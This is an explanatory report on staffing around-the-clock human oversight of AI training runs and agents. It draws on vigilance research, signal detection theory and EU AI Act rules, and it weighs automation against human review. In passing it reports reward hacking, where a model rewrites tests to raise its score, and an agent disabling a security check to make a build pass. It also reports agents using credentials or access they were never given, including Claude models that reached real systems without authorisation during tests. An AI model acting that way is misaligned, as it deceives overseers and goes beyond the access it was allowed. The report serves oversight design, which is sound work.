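# Staffing human oversight of AI training runs and agents around the clock

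## What runs around the clock and what people are asked to watch

In practice, human oversight of AI means that particular people notice when an AI system is going wrong and have the means and authority to correct or stop it. Training runs and agents make this a round-the-clock job because both continue through nights, weekends and holidays. A training run is the weeks or months of continuous computation in which a model learns. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's databases, with little or no human input between steps. Radar operators, control-room crews, nurses and pilots have kept comparable watches for decades, and a large body of research describes how well they do it. Research on people who watch AI is recent and limited, so much of the evidence on how to staff such a watch comes from these older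 occupations.

### Training runs

A language model starts a training run as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A big run repeats this cycle with new batches many thousands of times, on thousands of processors that exchange results in each cycle. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash loses only the work done since the last copy. Later phases often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

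No step in the training cycle needs a person, and idle processors cost nearly as much as busy ones. If a company rented 10,000 processors at two dollars an hour each, pausing for twelve hours every night would waste $240,000 a night and double the length of the run.

The most obvious problems are hardware failures. Because all the processors work in step, one failed processor or network cable can halt the whole run until a person or software isolates the broken part and restarts from a checkpoint. A chip that returns slightly wrong numbers without crashing can go unnoticed for much longer. Training can also become unstable, with the loss jumping and then either settling by itself or continuing to climb. If it keeps climbing, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and either skip some of the data or make smaller updates to the weights. Whoever is on duty has to guess whether the loss will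 settle, and the run keeps costing money while they wait to find out.

Cheating is harder to see. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. The score still goes up, so someone watching only the charts would think the run is going well.

### Agents

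An agent is a trained model working in a loop. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. One agent can start others and give them parts of the job. People start long jobs in the evening to have the results by morning, and companies run agents for customers in other time zones.

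The longest sessions in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works without human input grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, which covers a study Anthropic released in February 2026. These figures do not describe the typical session.

An agent with real permissions can do serious damage in far less time than that. It can delete a live database instead of a test copy, or access systems it has no permission to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error in an outside firm's test environment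 left the internet accessible. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error matters most for people on watch, because anyone who assumed the test environment was sealed would have had no reason to look for outside connections.

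### The four jobs

Organisations tend to use the one word "oversight" for four quite different jobs.

The first is continuous watching. For example, an engineer watching a training run's charts overnight might notice at two in the morning that the loss has been rising for an hour, too slowly to set off any alarm. People get worse at this kind of watching as the hours pass.

Answering alarms is different because the person doesn't have to watch anything before one goes off. A monitor is an automatic system, often another AI model, that reads what an agent or a training run does and flags what looks wrong. It might page a researcher at four in the morning because an agent has used a password that nobody gave it. The researcher then has to wake up, work out what happened and decide whether to pause the agent.

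People are also asked to approve actions beforehand. For example, a coding agent stops before deleting an old table of customer records, and an engineer presses yes or no. After enough harmless requests, people begin to press yes without reading. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed on its own more often than newcomers do, and also interrupt it more often. In effect, they have swapped approving for watching, which makes sense only while they are at their desks.

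The last task is reviewing work after it is done. For example, a reviewer might read the record of an agent's overnight work in the morning and find that the agent turned off a failing security check to get a program to build.

The four jobs need very different staffing at night. Reviewing can wait until a rested person starts work in the morning, but it can't prevent harm, so it suits work that someone can still undo. Approval comes before any harm, but the agent stands idle until somebody answers. If the agent can wait until morning, no one has to be up. Alarms need a person who can be reached and can think clearly soon after waking. Only continuous watching needs someone awake at the screens at every hour, and it is the most expensive of the four to staff.

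### Hits, misses and two ways to miss

All four jobs consist of repeatedly judging whether a case needs action. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, provides names for the four possible outcomes. Acting on a case that needs action is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Acting on a case that doesn't need action is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

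Behind those four counts lie two separate properties of the person's judgement. Sensitivity is how well the person tells signal from noise. Criterion is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (hits as a share of the cases that needed action) and the false-alarm rate F (false alarms as a share of the cases that did not):

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

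criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The formulas assume that the evidence for harmful cases and for harmless cases follows bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true in real work. A d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing. The person leans towards "no" when c is positive and towards "yes" when it is negative.

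Take three imaginary reviewers who each judge the same 1,000 agent actions, 100 of which really needed someone to step in.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Carla | 60 | 40 | 360 | 540 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Ben and Carla miss the same 40 cases out of 100 for different reasons. Ben can tell harmful from harmless as well as Ana can, but he wants to be nearly certain before he speaks up, perhaps because his manager complained the last time he stopped something unnecessarily. Carla isn't reluctant to speak up, but she can't tell the difference because she is tired or new, or because her screen doesn't show what she needs to know.

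Ben and Carla also need different remedies. If Ben relaxed his criterion to match Ana's, he would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful actions but raise about 80 more false alarms. To catch 90 the same way, Carla would also have to flag about 700 of the 900 harmless actions. Telling Carla to be more careful would therefore help very little, and a training course would not address Ben's problem. An organisation that records only misses cannot tell which problem a reviewer has.

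Most overseers would see far fewer than one harmful action in ten. If only 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, Ana would catch 9 and raise 999 false alarms at the same rates. In live work, nobody knows how many harmful actions the overseer missed. One way to estimate this is with planted tests, which are known problems inserted into the normal stream of work.

### How much there is to watch

The most detailed public figures on how much agents work come from Anthropic's study of its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March. For research staff alone, the ratio was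 19 to 1, according to Park (2026) in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean account of the study. The count covers sessions that an employee started directly and any further agents those sessions started. It omits waits of more than half an hour and assumes each employee works 40 hours a week. It also seems to exclude agents that run on a schedule with no employee in the conversation, which are plausibly the ones most likely to be working overnight.

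In some departments, AI agents produce more text than people can read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by an engineer who writes about software failures, goes through the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week of their own agents' output at 250 words a minute. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it is 424 hours, far more than the 168 hours in a week. That is more than six million words, or full-time reading for about ten people per engineer. Such a department can't review everything afterwards, so people see only a selection, which is increasingly chosen by another AI model.

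In interactive sessions, agents sat idle for about 80% of the elapsed time, waiting for a person to reply. Their requests do not arrive in order of urgency. One engineer in the study, quoted by Hochstein, compared the agents to children who sound just as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, dates these figures to autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Among infrastructure staff, the share reached 29%.

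That doubling is easy to overinterpret. The figure is a share of sessions, not of working hours, and it comes from an automatic classifier that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Park's list of what the classifier counted includes planning for other agents, reviewing their output and monitoring them, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works, so the figure covers much more than checking. It also misses any log reading that engineers do without opening a chat about it. Anthropic has not released the underlying data, and the company tripled in size within a year, which makes any trend in the figures hard to interpret. The increase is still believable, and it fits the rest of the study.

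The figures don't measure how well the checking works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how well people oversee the actions of AI agents as one of three things the company wants to measure and publish.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, grade students or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret and override that output, and halt the system with a stop button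 or something similar.

Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amending law, known as the digital omnibus, that delays them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Under that timetable, neither duty applies yet.

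Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will not cover most of the work described above. The Act exempts research and development on a system before it reaches the market, which includes a typical training run, and writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. A company could still use the two articles as a checklist. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority is worth adopting, because overseers who aren't allowed to stop anything can only watch. But the articles would not help the company plan a rota, since neither sets a maximum shift length or a response time. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must generally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

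## How attention falls during a watch

Psychologists have studied continuous watching longer than the other three jobs. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. In 1948 he published his measurements of what psychologists now call the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they watch.

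### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

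Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly for the rest of it, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the crews of armoured vehicles. Observers who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also gave some observers a second thing to attend to during the two-hour watch. One group waited for instructions by telephone and received a single message, after an hour, telling them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their overall performance worse, but detection rose sharply when the message arrived. Another group watched a display board as well, and Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals when an aircraft on the board entered a "danger zone" after an hour, but the warning made no difference.

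The telephone call may have helped because it was encouraging or because it interrupted the watch, and this experiment can't separate the two. The danger-zone result suggests that managers can't rely on explaining the stakes to keep a night watch alert.

Later researchers found much the same curve in many other tasks. The fall is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Its size varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to a little above 50% in the other two. After half an hour, people still detect many signals, but they miss noticeably more than at the start.

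The evidence for these curves is also weaker than their fame suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection of stationary signals fell only slightly, with almost all of the fall in about the first 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, produced bigger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that hardly any of the experimenters had established how well their observers could see the signal when fresh. Many had averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides when most of the fall happens.

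### What gets worse

A falling hit rate can mean that the watcher has lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Suppose an engineer starts the night by catching 85% of harmful agent actions and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ (the measure of sensitivity) of 2.68. An hour later she catches only 75%. If her false-alarm rate has fallen to about 2.2%, her d′ is still 2.68, and she has become more reluctant to flag actions. If it is still 5%, her d′ has dropped to 2.32, and she has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

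Almost as soon as psychologists began measuring which of these happens, they disagreed. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, found a clear loss of sensitivity.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In his first experiment, people listened to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute, over three 15-minute blocks. Some did a simultaneous task, in which each sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone hidden in some of the bursts, so the sound itself contained everything they needed to decide. Others did a successive task, in which each sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Signals made up the same share of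 the sounds at both speeds.

Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, as they do when people adopt a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the task was successive and the sounds came fast. In a second experiment, which used lights, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task. Parasuraman's survey of earlier research showed the same pattern, although sensitivity didn't fall in every fast successive task.

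In 1995 Judi See and colleagues concluded that the loss of sensitivity was much more common than that. They collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and the great majority showed some loss. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last part of the watch by the unexplained variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with a few extreme values (one near 5) pulling the mean up. An effect of 0.73 does not mean a 73% fall, and it doesn't translate directly into a number of missed signals.

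See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, such as spotting a brighter flash, from cognitive ones, such as spotting a particular digit. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted effect rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous cognitive tasks, it rose to about 0.5. In simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks, a faster pace went with a slightly smaller effect.

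This matters when applying Parasuraman's rule to agents. An engineer who skims a fast-moving log for commands that look unusual compared with yesterday's relies on memory, but the log is text, and fast successive tasks with symbols did not show the largest declines. Displaying yesterday's commands next to today's would still be an easy way to remove the need for memory, though experiments with tones and flashes are not a reliable guide to how much it would help.

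Another problem is statistical, because most people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. If the rate starts near zero, it has no room to fall, so a watcher who adopts a stricter criterion will appear to have lost sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016 and backed it with an experiment. People watched a stream of words and looked for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which tempted people into more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the targets and these other creatures' names, the shift in criterion remained and the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

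Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it goes too far when applied to the whole literature, much of which Thomson and colleagues ignored. They also stress a third possibility, that the person sometimes stops attending to the screen entirely. Such lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, so in the usual calculations they can look like a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity, or both.

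Researchers can detect lapses by varying the strength of the signals, because a person who isn't paying attention will miss even the obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani (2021) did this and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same method have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses, so those two are the safest to plan for. A clearer chart would not help an engineer who has stopped looking at it. An engineer who is looking but hesitates to wake a colleague may need a written rule about when to do so.

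### Why it happens

The best-known explanation, which Joel Warm and colleagues argued for, is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources that cannot refill during the watch. If they are right, people should find watching demanding, attention should fall faster on harder tasks, and rest should restore performance.

Another group of psychologists, led by Ian Robertson, blamed monotony. They argued that people start responding automatically and their minds wander. This explanation predicts the opposite pattern, in which performance falls most on the dullest and easiest tasks and nobody feels any strain.

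Grier and colleagues (2003) tested whether detection falls because observers stop making an effort or because the effort depletes them. Some observers pressed a button for each rare signal, as in Mackworth's test. Others used a format that Robertson's group had designed to make responding routine, in which they pressed the button for every ordinary event and held back when the signal came. Detection fell in both versions, and observers rated them equally demanding and stressful. So people who miss signals are mostly still making an effort. The ratings are limited evidence for depletion, though, because forcing oneself to stay on a dull task is also hard work.

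In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the mind keeps comparing the current task with whatever else it could be doing, and that this kind of effort is the feeling of passing up the alternatives. On this account, attention should last longer when the task becomes more rewarding or when the end is in sight. Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015 in which the total amount of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose the ability to keep it on the task, and more of it goes to daydreaming.

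Several results fit the cost theory better than simple depletion. For example, people often recover towards the end of a session when they can tell that it is nearly over, though knowing this would not restore a depleted resource. But the theory does not easily explain Mackworth's danger zone, where the stakes supposedly rose and performance did not improve. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) concludes that motivation has a real but modest effect.

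Complicated displays should worsen the decline if depletion causes it and lessen it if boredom does, but experiments have produced conflicting results. J. A. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. Michel Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

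A fourth explanation is that people adjust to how often signals actually occur. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people at first expect too many signals and report too many, then cut back until their reports match the true rate. This would produce a stricter criterion even in someone fully rested. It also fits the finding that people who trained with frequent signals detected more of them in later sessions, even after signals had become rare.

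Klein and Feltmate think there is some truth in each of these theories and that several processes usually operate at once. This seems right, but it makes a remedy harder to choose. A watcher whose attention has run out needs rest, while a different task might work just as well for one who is bored.

### Breaks, other tasks and feedback

Rest has the best record for keeping attention from falling, starting with Mackworth's half-hour rest. In 1958 McCormack found that people's responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and sped up again after an interruption, especially a longer one. Short breaks may be enough, though. In the same year Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, and both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses shrank markedly.

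It is less clear whether a change of task can replace rest. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that brief, rare switches to another task could prevent the decline in attention. They argued that people stop responding to a goal they hold in mind for too long, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and that dropping the goal for a moment refreshes it. If they are right, an engineer could stay alert during a watch by occasionally doing something else briefly, such as answering an email.

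Later experiments did not support such a simple solution. A spatial memory task interfered with a visual watch that relied on the same kind of thinking, even when people did not have to remember anything during the watch. Even rest breaks have sometimes failed to help. Switching from one stream of agent logs to another probably gives an engineer little rest.

Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies and sorted the remedies into 18 kinds. The review judged sleep and breaks, things people eat or drink, meditation, and changes to the task to be the most sustainable in real workplaces. Sustainable here means that an organisation could keep the remedy up, even if it has little effect. Caffeine and the drug modafinil can reduce the decline in attention substantially but do not eliminate it.

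Feedback helped observers in Mackworth's experiments sustain their performance. On a real watch, an organisation would need to plant tests to have any results to give its observers.

Practice also helps under some conditions. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials, until they recognised the signal automatically, and their detection then stayed steady for the whole session. Such training would suit a watch for a few well-understood faults, but it would be less help to an engineer whose job is to notice an agent doing something no agent has done before.

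### Watching a machine that is usually right

In all of these experiments, the observer looked for the signal directly. Most people who oversee AI systems rely on a machine to find what they are looking for, and they need to notice when the machine is wrong. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine that is usually right less often than its error rate warrants.

The classic demonstration is an experiment that Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to catch any fault the system missed. The system worked equally well throughout for some people, and alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes for others. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its performance was constant and about 82%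 when it varied. They caught nearly all the failures when their only job was to watch the engine gauges.

So the people in the constant group were able to see the failures, but they had other things to do and no reason to keep checking the system. An engineer who writes code while a dependable monitor watches the agents is in a similar position. Making the monitor less dependable on purpose would make no sense, but the result is a good reason not to count that engineer as watching the agents.

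Molloy and Parasuraman then tested a system that failed only once in half an hour, which is closer to how rarely good automation fails. Among people who had several tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came near the end of the session than near the start.

In a more recent two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones. One of their tasks was to accept or overrule software's decisions about which tanks in a photograph were enemy tanks. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other. With the worse software, the students' accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined for about an hour, and then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the drones were nearly at the end of their routes. Performance held up better on an easier task, counting green diamonds.

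Tired students did not rely more on the software, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In the tank task, they accepted its decisions too readily at first and overruled it too often by the end. Complacency is therefore only one way people misjudge a machine over a long shift. The students were civilians with an hour's training. They had to respond to every decision, which may explain why their attention lasted longer than Mackworth's half-hour.

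### The argument about real workplaces

Critics have long doubted that any of this applies to real jobs. Robert Mackie pointed out in 1987 that workers who monitor screens often get breaks, which laboratory subjects do not. Peter Hancock went further in 2013 and argued that the experiments themselves cause the decline in attention, because they bore people with a dull display they can't control.

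The classic experiments may be a poor guide to driving. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) lists 18 features of those experiments, such as an isolated observer, rare signals and a prolonged task, and checks for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. Tasks that consisted of normal driving shared only 36% of the features on average. The true figure could be higher, because the original researchers did not report enough detail to judge another 46%. Even so, Mackworth's results do not prove that drivers' attention falls after half an hour.

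Warm and colleagues replied that automation keeps turning active jobs into monitoring jobs, so work is becoming more like the laboratory task. Their own drone simulations partly supported both sides. In one, people got worse at detecting threat warnings over about half an hour. In a later version, they could use a mouse to destroy each threat they found, and the decline disappeared. This is roughly what Hancock would predict, since the second group had something to do.

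Sharpe and colleagues cite field evidence that performance deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. Lifeguards have shown a decline after only five minutes, which experience reduced but did not eliminate. Sharpe and colleagues also report very large effect sizes (partial eta squared, often above 0.70) and take them to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That reads too much into the statistic, which can leave out stable differences between people. It shows that the decline is regular, but the decline may still be small.

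Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that no one can be perfectly vigilant, because attention pulses several times a second, the brain networks behind it fluctuate, and even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses. They are probably right, but Mackie and Hancock never claimed that anyone could watch perfectly. Attention pulses this way in the first minute of a shift as well as in the third hour, so a manager can't use the pulses to decide when to relieve someone.

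The critics have shown that a job with variety, breaks and some control can escape much of the decline in attention. An engineer watching a system that rarely fails overnight has little of these unless somebody designs them into the job, and may also be short of sleep. It would be reckless to assume that the laboratory results don't apply to this work because some other jobs are exceptions.

### People watching AI agents

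An engineer who reads a monitor's flags about agents does work very similar to that of a network security analyst, which is probably the closest established occupation. Analysts investigate each of a list of automatic alerts, most of them false, to find the few real attacks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous, and treats the analysts' capacity for sustained attention as a limit on how well they can protect a network.

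Watching agents could also be easier than watching Mackworth's clock because a command stays in the log, while the pointer's skip was over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal remains in view. If that holds for text and charts, an engineer who stops paying attention for two minutes can look back and see that the loss has been climbing or that an agent has opened a file it should not have. But looking back does not help if the agent has already deleted the database, and a log that scrolls faster than anyone can read is not really in view.

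Anthropic's study of its own staff does not measure what share of the agents' mistakes people notice, or whether that share falls between the first hour and the second. Sharpe and colleagues know of very little research on how teams share out attention alongside AI monitoring tools. They worry that each person will assume that a colleague, or the AI itself, is paying attention.

For now, claims that people can watch agents for 30 minutes, or for four hours, are extrapolated from other jobs. An organisation could produce its own figures by recording when each watch starts and comparing how many planted tests people catch, and how many false alarms they raise, near the start and end of the watch.

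## Deciding which tasks people keep and which to automate

People are poor at watching for rare events, so an organisation should automate most of that monitoring. It can't automate all of it, because some signals only make sense to a person who knows what the run or agent was supposed to be doing. One way to divide the work is to list what could go wrong and ask the same five questions about each possibility.

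### Five questions

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages that can be automated separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. For risky work, they recommended automating the gathering and analysis much more fully than the choice of response. The questions below help to decide how far to automate each stage of a particular task.

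1. How often does it happen? If it happens several times a day, people can't handle every case by hand, and engineers have plenty of past cases on which to test an automatic response. If it happens once a year, a machine should still do the watching, but nobody will know how well an automatic response works.
2. How fast does harm follow? If an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, open a laptop and understand the problem, and the damage takes ten seconds, software has to block the action or pause the agent before the engineer arrives.
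3. Can someone define the signal in advance? "This processor has stopped responding" is easy to turn into a rule. "The agents are acting strangely" is not, so a person has to look at what they are doing from time to time.
4. Does judging it take context? Software can see that an agent wants to delete a table. An engineer may know that the finance team needs that table on Monday.
5. Can the action be undone? The action is whatever would go ahead without a person, such as a restart, a pause or a deletion. A wrong but reversible action costs only some time, so a machine can act first and report later. A person should decide on anything irreversible beforehand.

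Whether a person or software should watch for an event depends mostly on how often it happens and how clearly it can be defined. How fast it unfolds determines whether software must act before a person arrives. Who makes the final decision depends on how much context it requires and whether the action can be undone. Nobody has tested these questions as a set, so the answers are a first draft that an organisation should revise after its own incidents.

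The table applies them to eight tasks. The frequencies are rough guesses for a company with one large training run and several hundred agents.

| Task | How often | Harm follows in | Definable in advance? | Needs context? | Can it be undone? | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A processor (GPU) fails | Every few hours | Seconds, because the run halts | Yes | No | Yes | Software swaps the machine and restarts the run. It pages an engineer if several restarts fail. |
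| The run hangs with no error message | About weekly | Minutes | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes | Software removes suspect machines and restarts. An engineer looks for the cause the next day. |
| Training loss jumps | Weekly or less | Minutes to hours | The jump, but not its cause | Yes | Yes, from a checkpoint | Software pauses the run after a big jump. An engineer decides whether to skip data or change settings. |
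| Reward rises because the model is cheating | Unknown | Hours to days | Only known tricks | Yes | Yes, by repeating some training | A monitor flags suspicious attempts. A researcher reads a sample every working day. |
| An agent asks to delete a live table | Several times a day | Seconds after approval | Yes | Yes | Only with a good backup | Software blocks the deletion until a person decides. |
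| An agent uses a password nobody gave it | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | Mostly | Yes | Access can be withdrawn, but leaked data can't be recalled | Software cuts off the access and pages someone. |
| Many agents start behaving oddly | Rarely | Minutes to hours | No | Yes | Depends on their permissions | Software groups similar events. A person judges them and can pause all the agents. |
| An agent gets a plausible result by a wrong method | Often | Days, once someone uses the result | Rarely | Yes | Usually | An expert in the subject reviews the work afterwards. |

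Noticing odd behaviour across many agents is the only one of these tasks that gives a company a strong reason to have somebody monitoring overnight. Even then, the company could remove its agents' riskier permissions every evening and have people check for odd behaviour in the morning.

### How far training runs already look after themselves

Replacing a failed processor is the easiest task in the table to automate, and published accounts of large runs show that companies have automated it quickly.

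In late 2021, Meta began training OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 processors. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led Meta's engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, or more than once every two days. Each time, they had to test the machines to find the faulty ones. They estimated that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically. The loss also kept diverging, which they dealt with partly by limiting how far any one batch of data could move the weights.

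Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* discloses, among other things, the human work behind the model's training run. Meta also published the full 114-page logbook, which records how engineers on an on-call rotation kept the training going. A page of technical notes titled *OPT-175B* estimates that the run was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the processors always ran at their top speed.

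Meta's Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 processors, more than 16 times as many. It was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of these interruptions were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that people had to intervene significantly only three times and that automation handled the rest. This count is only loosely comparable with the 35 manual restarts, because it leaves out an unknown amount of smaller manual work. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or roughly one every four hours. Engineers often cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure divides the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance.

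ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has also automated much of the diagnosis. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, software that checks the operating system every 2 seconds, the processors every 10 and the network every 30. Without these checks, most such faults show up only when the training software times out after about ten minutes.

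When a check clearly points to a broken machine, ByteRobust replaces the machine with a spare and restarts the run. If the cause is unclear, it stops the run and tests the hardware. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the run, and if the run fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest code changes. As a last resort, it splits the machines into small groups in two different ways and repeats the training on each group. The faulty machine is the one that belongs to a failing group both times.

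ByteRobust often removes more machines than it needs to. When a run hangs, it may remove eight machines although only one or two are faulty, and engineers look for the fault later. In one case that search took several days while training continued. Leaving six or seven healthy machines idle matters little in a run that uses 1,200. The software can act on weak evidence because removing machines is so easy to reverse.

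With the ByteRobust software, a three-month training run on 9,600 processors spent up to 97% of its time making progress. Wan and colleagues break down 300 incidents from two production runs. In about two thirds, the software replaced machines after a clear error, and 51 were changes the engineers wanted to make. The count includes only incidents ByteRobust resolved, so it can't show how often people had to step in when the software failed.

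Some faults are still slow to fix. The most common processor errors took about a minute and a half to resolve, but when calculations began returning values that were not numbers, fixing the problem took 71 minutes on average. Chips that silently compute wrong results are even harder to deal with. In one such case, finding the machines responsible took more than eight hours of tests, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults.

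Smaller operations get more modest results from automation. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of training on a cluster of 504 processors managed by Lablup's software. After a failure, the software could wait ten minutes and try again, repeatedly if necessary. The run resumed in four of the 12 episodes where it did this. Lablup compares this 33% success rate with 12.5% for sessions that people started by hand, but an episode could contain many attempts. Only four of the 61 automatic retries worked, so a single retry was less likely to succeed than a single manual start.

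A better reason to automate retries is that some failures happen at night or on weekends, when nobody can respond quickly. As a result, half of the manual recoveries took more than 3.3 hours and the slowest took 53, while the median for the four automatic recoveries was 1.9 hours. But in one episode, automatic retries failed 30 times in a row because the underlying problem remained. In another, they failed for hours because nobody had renewed the software licences after replacing some hardware. Lablup recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt and, for some types of error, stopping the retries and calling an operator.

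Teams that share their machines may not be able to restart a training run immediately. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that once other users had joined the new cluster used to train the Salamandra language models, every new job had to queue until enough machines were free.

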